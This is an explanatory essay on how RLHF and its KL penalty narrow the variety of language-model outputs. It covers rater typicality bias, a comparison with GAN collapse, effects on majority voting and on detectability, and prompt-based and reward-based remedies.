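If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever β is. But if one answer's reward is even slightly higher, a small enough β multiplies that ratio by a large factor in its favor.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a familiar good answer 50% of the time, an unusual good answer 5% and a bad answer 45%. The good answers have a reward of 1 and the bad one 0, and β is 0.1. Each good answer's probability is then multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before all three are rescaled to add up to one. The table also shows what happens if the reward model gives the familiar answer a bonus of 0.1.

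| | Familiar good answer | Unusual good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Equal rewards, β = 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.004% |
| Bonus of 0.1, β = 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0.001% |
| Bonus of 0.1, β = 0.02 | 99.93% | 0.07% | Practically 0 |

In the second row, the model has only dropped the bad answer, though this makes it look much more repetitive. The familiar answer is still ten times as common as the unusual one. This is the removal of errors that Karouzos and colleagues separated out. With the bonus, the ratio rises from 10 to 27, which is real narrowing. At β = 0.02, the same bonus raises it to nearly 1,500.

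A KL penalty can keep every answer possible and still leave some answers very rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty the best generator gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. That is true in the strict sense that no probability reaches zero, but in the last row of the table a user would have to ask about 1,500 times to expect one unusual answer.

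*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse in diversity to the goal of maximizing average reward. The average doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among equally good answers, so the model gets no reward for keeping all of them. The KL penalty opposes this collapse, so the pressure toward it is stronger without the penalty.

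Ziegler and colleagues found that training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the table shows the direction of the pressure on diversity more than its size.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Why would a reward model give a familiar answer a bonus? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who label the data. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the effect typicality bias, and model it by adding a term to the true quality of an answer:

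r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x).

The log-probability under a pretrained model stands for how typical a text is, and α for how strongly raters prefer typical text. Among answers of equal quality, the RLHF optimum is proportional to π_ref raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, so any positive α makes common answers more common. In the three-answer example, the bonus of 0.1 corresponds to an α of only 0.043, because log(0.50/0.05) is about 2.3. With β = 0.1, γ is 1.43, which raises the original probability ratio of 10 to the ratio of about 27 found above.

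To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These values can't be used directly in the example because they are based on average log-probabilities per token and a different reward scale.

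The evidence for a preference is good, but it doesn't by itself show that the preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear prose may well be more probable under a language model. Part of α could therefore reflect quality that the correctness score missed. Either way, the policy loses variety, roughly as if whole answers were sampled at a lower temperature.

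### How this differs from collapse in a GAN

A discriminator that trains alongside the generator lowers its score for an answer the generator gives more often than people do. Suppose people give the two good answers equally often and never give the bad one, while the generator gives the familiar answer 91% of the time and the unusual one 9%. The ideal discriminator's logit is log(0.5/0.91), or about −0.6, for the familiar answer and log(0.5/0.09), or about 1.7, for the unusual one, so the next update makes the unusual answer more likely. A frozen reward model scores both at 1, and would still do so if the generator stopped giving the unusual answer. The discriminator's correction probably explains why VARL's stories were more varied than those of a model trained only to win comparisons.

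The KL penalty does penalize the generator for overusing an answer, since log(π/π_ref) grows as the answer becomes more common. It has the form of a discriminator's score with the sign reversed, but with the starting model in place of human text. So it pulls the generator toward the starting model's ratio of 10 to 1, while a discriminator would push it toward the human ratio of 1 to 1. The penalty's weight, β, is also usually small.

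In practice, GANs still collapsed, but in a different way from RLHF models. A collapsed GAN can cycle between a few outputs, which need not be any good. RLHF gives a model no incentive to move away from the answer it has settled on, and that answer at least scored well with a reward model trained on human preferences.

### When a narrow range does harm

Losing variety counted against text GANs because their task was to reproduce a distribution. When Caccia and colleagues used a temperature sweep to account for the lost variety, the GANs' apparent gains vanished. The loss matters less for an assistant, because its users usually read one answer and want it to be good. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, 16 stories from the pretrained Olmo 3 contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, while 16 from the final models contained only about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred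 the final models' stories more than 97% of the time.

The narrow range hurts when someone samples many answers and expects them to differ. In mathematics, people often sample 16 solutions and take the most frequent result. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The version with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from this voting, and the other gained 7. On questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning raises accuracy on a single attempt but often lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

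Questions about values are a harder case because the missing answers may be other people's views. On a set of conversations about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the pretrained model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that which perspectives disappeared can't be told from their scores. Creative writers notice the problem too. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* criticizes prose that all sounds like ChatGPT and models that won't write poetry without rhyme.

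A single reader may never notice the repetition, because it shows only across many answers. Jiang and colleagues worry that, across millions of users, people who keep seeing similar text will start to think alike. Their study measured models, not people, so it doesn't test whether this happens.

### Is RLHF text easier to detect?

Text GANs were trained to produce text that a discriminator could not tell from human writing. RLHF never had this aim, and there is little direct evidence of how well its output passes for human writing. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) ran two detectors on the output of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO. The scores in the table are the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text,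 so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and detector | Pretrained | Supervised | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering technical questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering technical questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text easier to detect, but this holds for only one of their two tasks. On the technical questions, which mix prose with computer code, PPO's output was harder to detect than the supervised model's.

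The instruction result has weaknesses as well. Each test used only 100 human texts and 100 generated ones. The human texts were answers to biomedical questions, but most of the models' instructions were not biomedical questions. PPO also made the answers longer, and both detectors generally did better on longer text.

The three-answer example suggests why the effect could go either way. Suppose again that people give the two good answers equally often. The best possible detector, shown one answer at a time from an equal mix of human and machine text, would be right 72.5% of the time against the reference model, whose bad answers make it easier to detect. Against the RLHF model, it would be right 70% of the time with equal rewards and 73% with the bonus for familiarity. RLHF makes the model harder to detect by removing errors, but easier to detect by increasing repetition. Which matters more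 depends on how bad the starting model was and how far the training narrowed its range of answers.

Both detectors were also general-purpose tools. A discriminator trained on one model's output can recognize that output much more easily, and RLHF does not train the model to evade such a discriminator. TextGAIL did train its generator against one, which made the generator's output harder for a new classifier to recognize.

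### Getting variety back with prompts

The unusual answers are still in the model, so a different prompt may bring them out. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses to a request, with a probability for each. They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets the most typical distribution, which should resemble what the model saw in pretraining. When they asked for US states in the ordinary way, models kept naming California and Texas. With the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large body of web text.

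In creative writing, the prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and Zhang and colleagues report that it recovered 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity. The gain may not come from the probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model for all the answers it can think of. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 78% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

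Even a small change in a prompt's wording affects the measured variety of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new phrasings of their metaphor request on twelve topics. One phrasing, which told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, more than tripled one measure of variety across the 15 models and cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the measured gain may be new wording for the same ideas.

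Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that inference-time changes alone cannot solve the problem. Their evidence is that preventing the Think models from reasoning first left their answers just as uniform. This rules out one remedy, but they did not test prompts that ask for variety.

### Changing the reward

Other methods change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. In the three-answer example, the unusual answer needs an extra β · log(0.50/0.05), or about 0.23, for both good answers to end at 50%. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides an answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving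 it. When the model is at 91% and 9%, the familiar answer's reward is 1.1 and the unusual one's is 11, so training makes the unusual answer more likely until the two are equally common. Like a discriminator's score, and unlike a frozen reward, the scaled reward falls when the model overuses an answer.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more modest gains, with diversity 6% to 18% higher than with standard RLHF, depending on the model. *The Choice of Divergence* proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance from the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that changing the penalty may not be enough, since the KL divergence in the other direction can also lead to a narrow optimum.

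Rewarding rare answers has two difficulties. First, these methods depend on the probability of an exact text, and a long text can be rare just because of its wording. A model could earn the bonus by describing the same river in stranger language. Second, someone has to decide which answers are equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. Some drop is inevitable, because small differences are harder to rank. But if a reward model scores one answer higher when people rate both equally, a policy gradient with a small β will train the model to favour that answer consistently.
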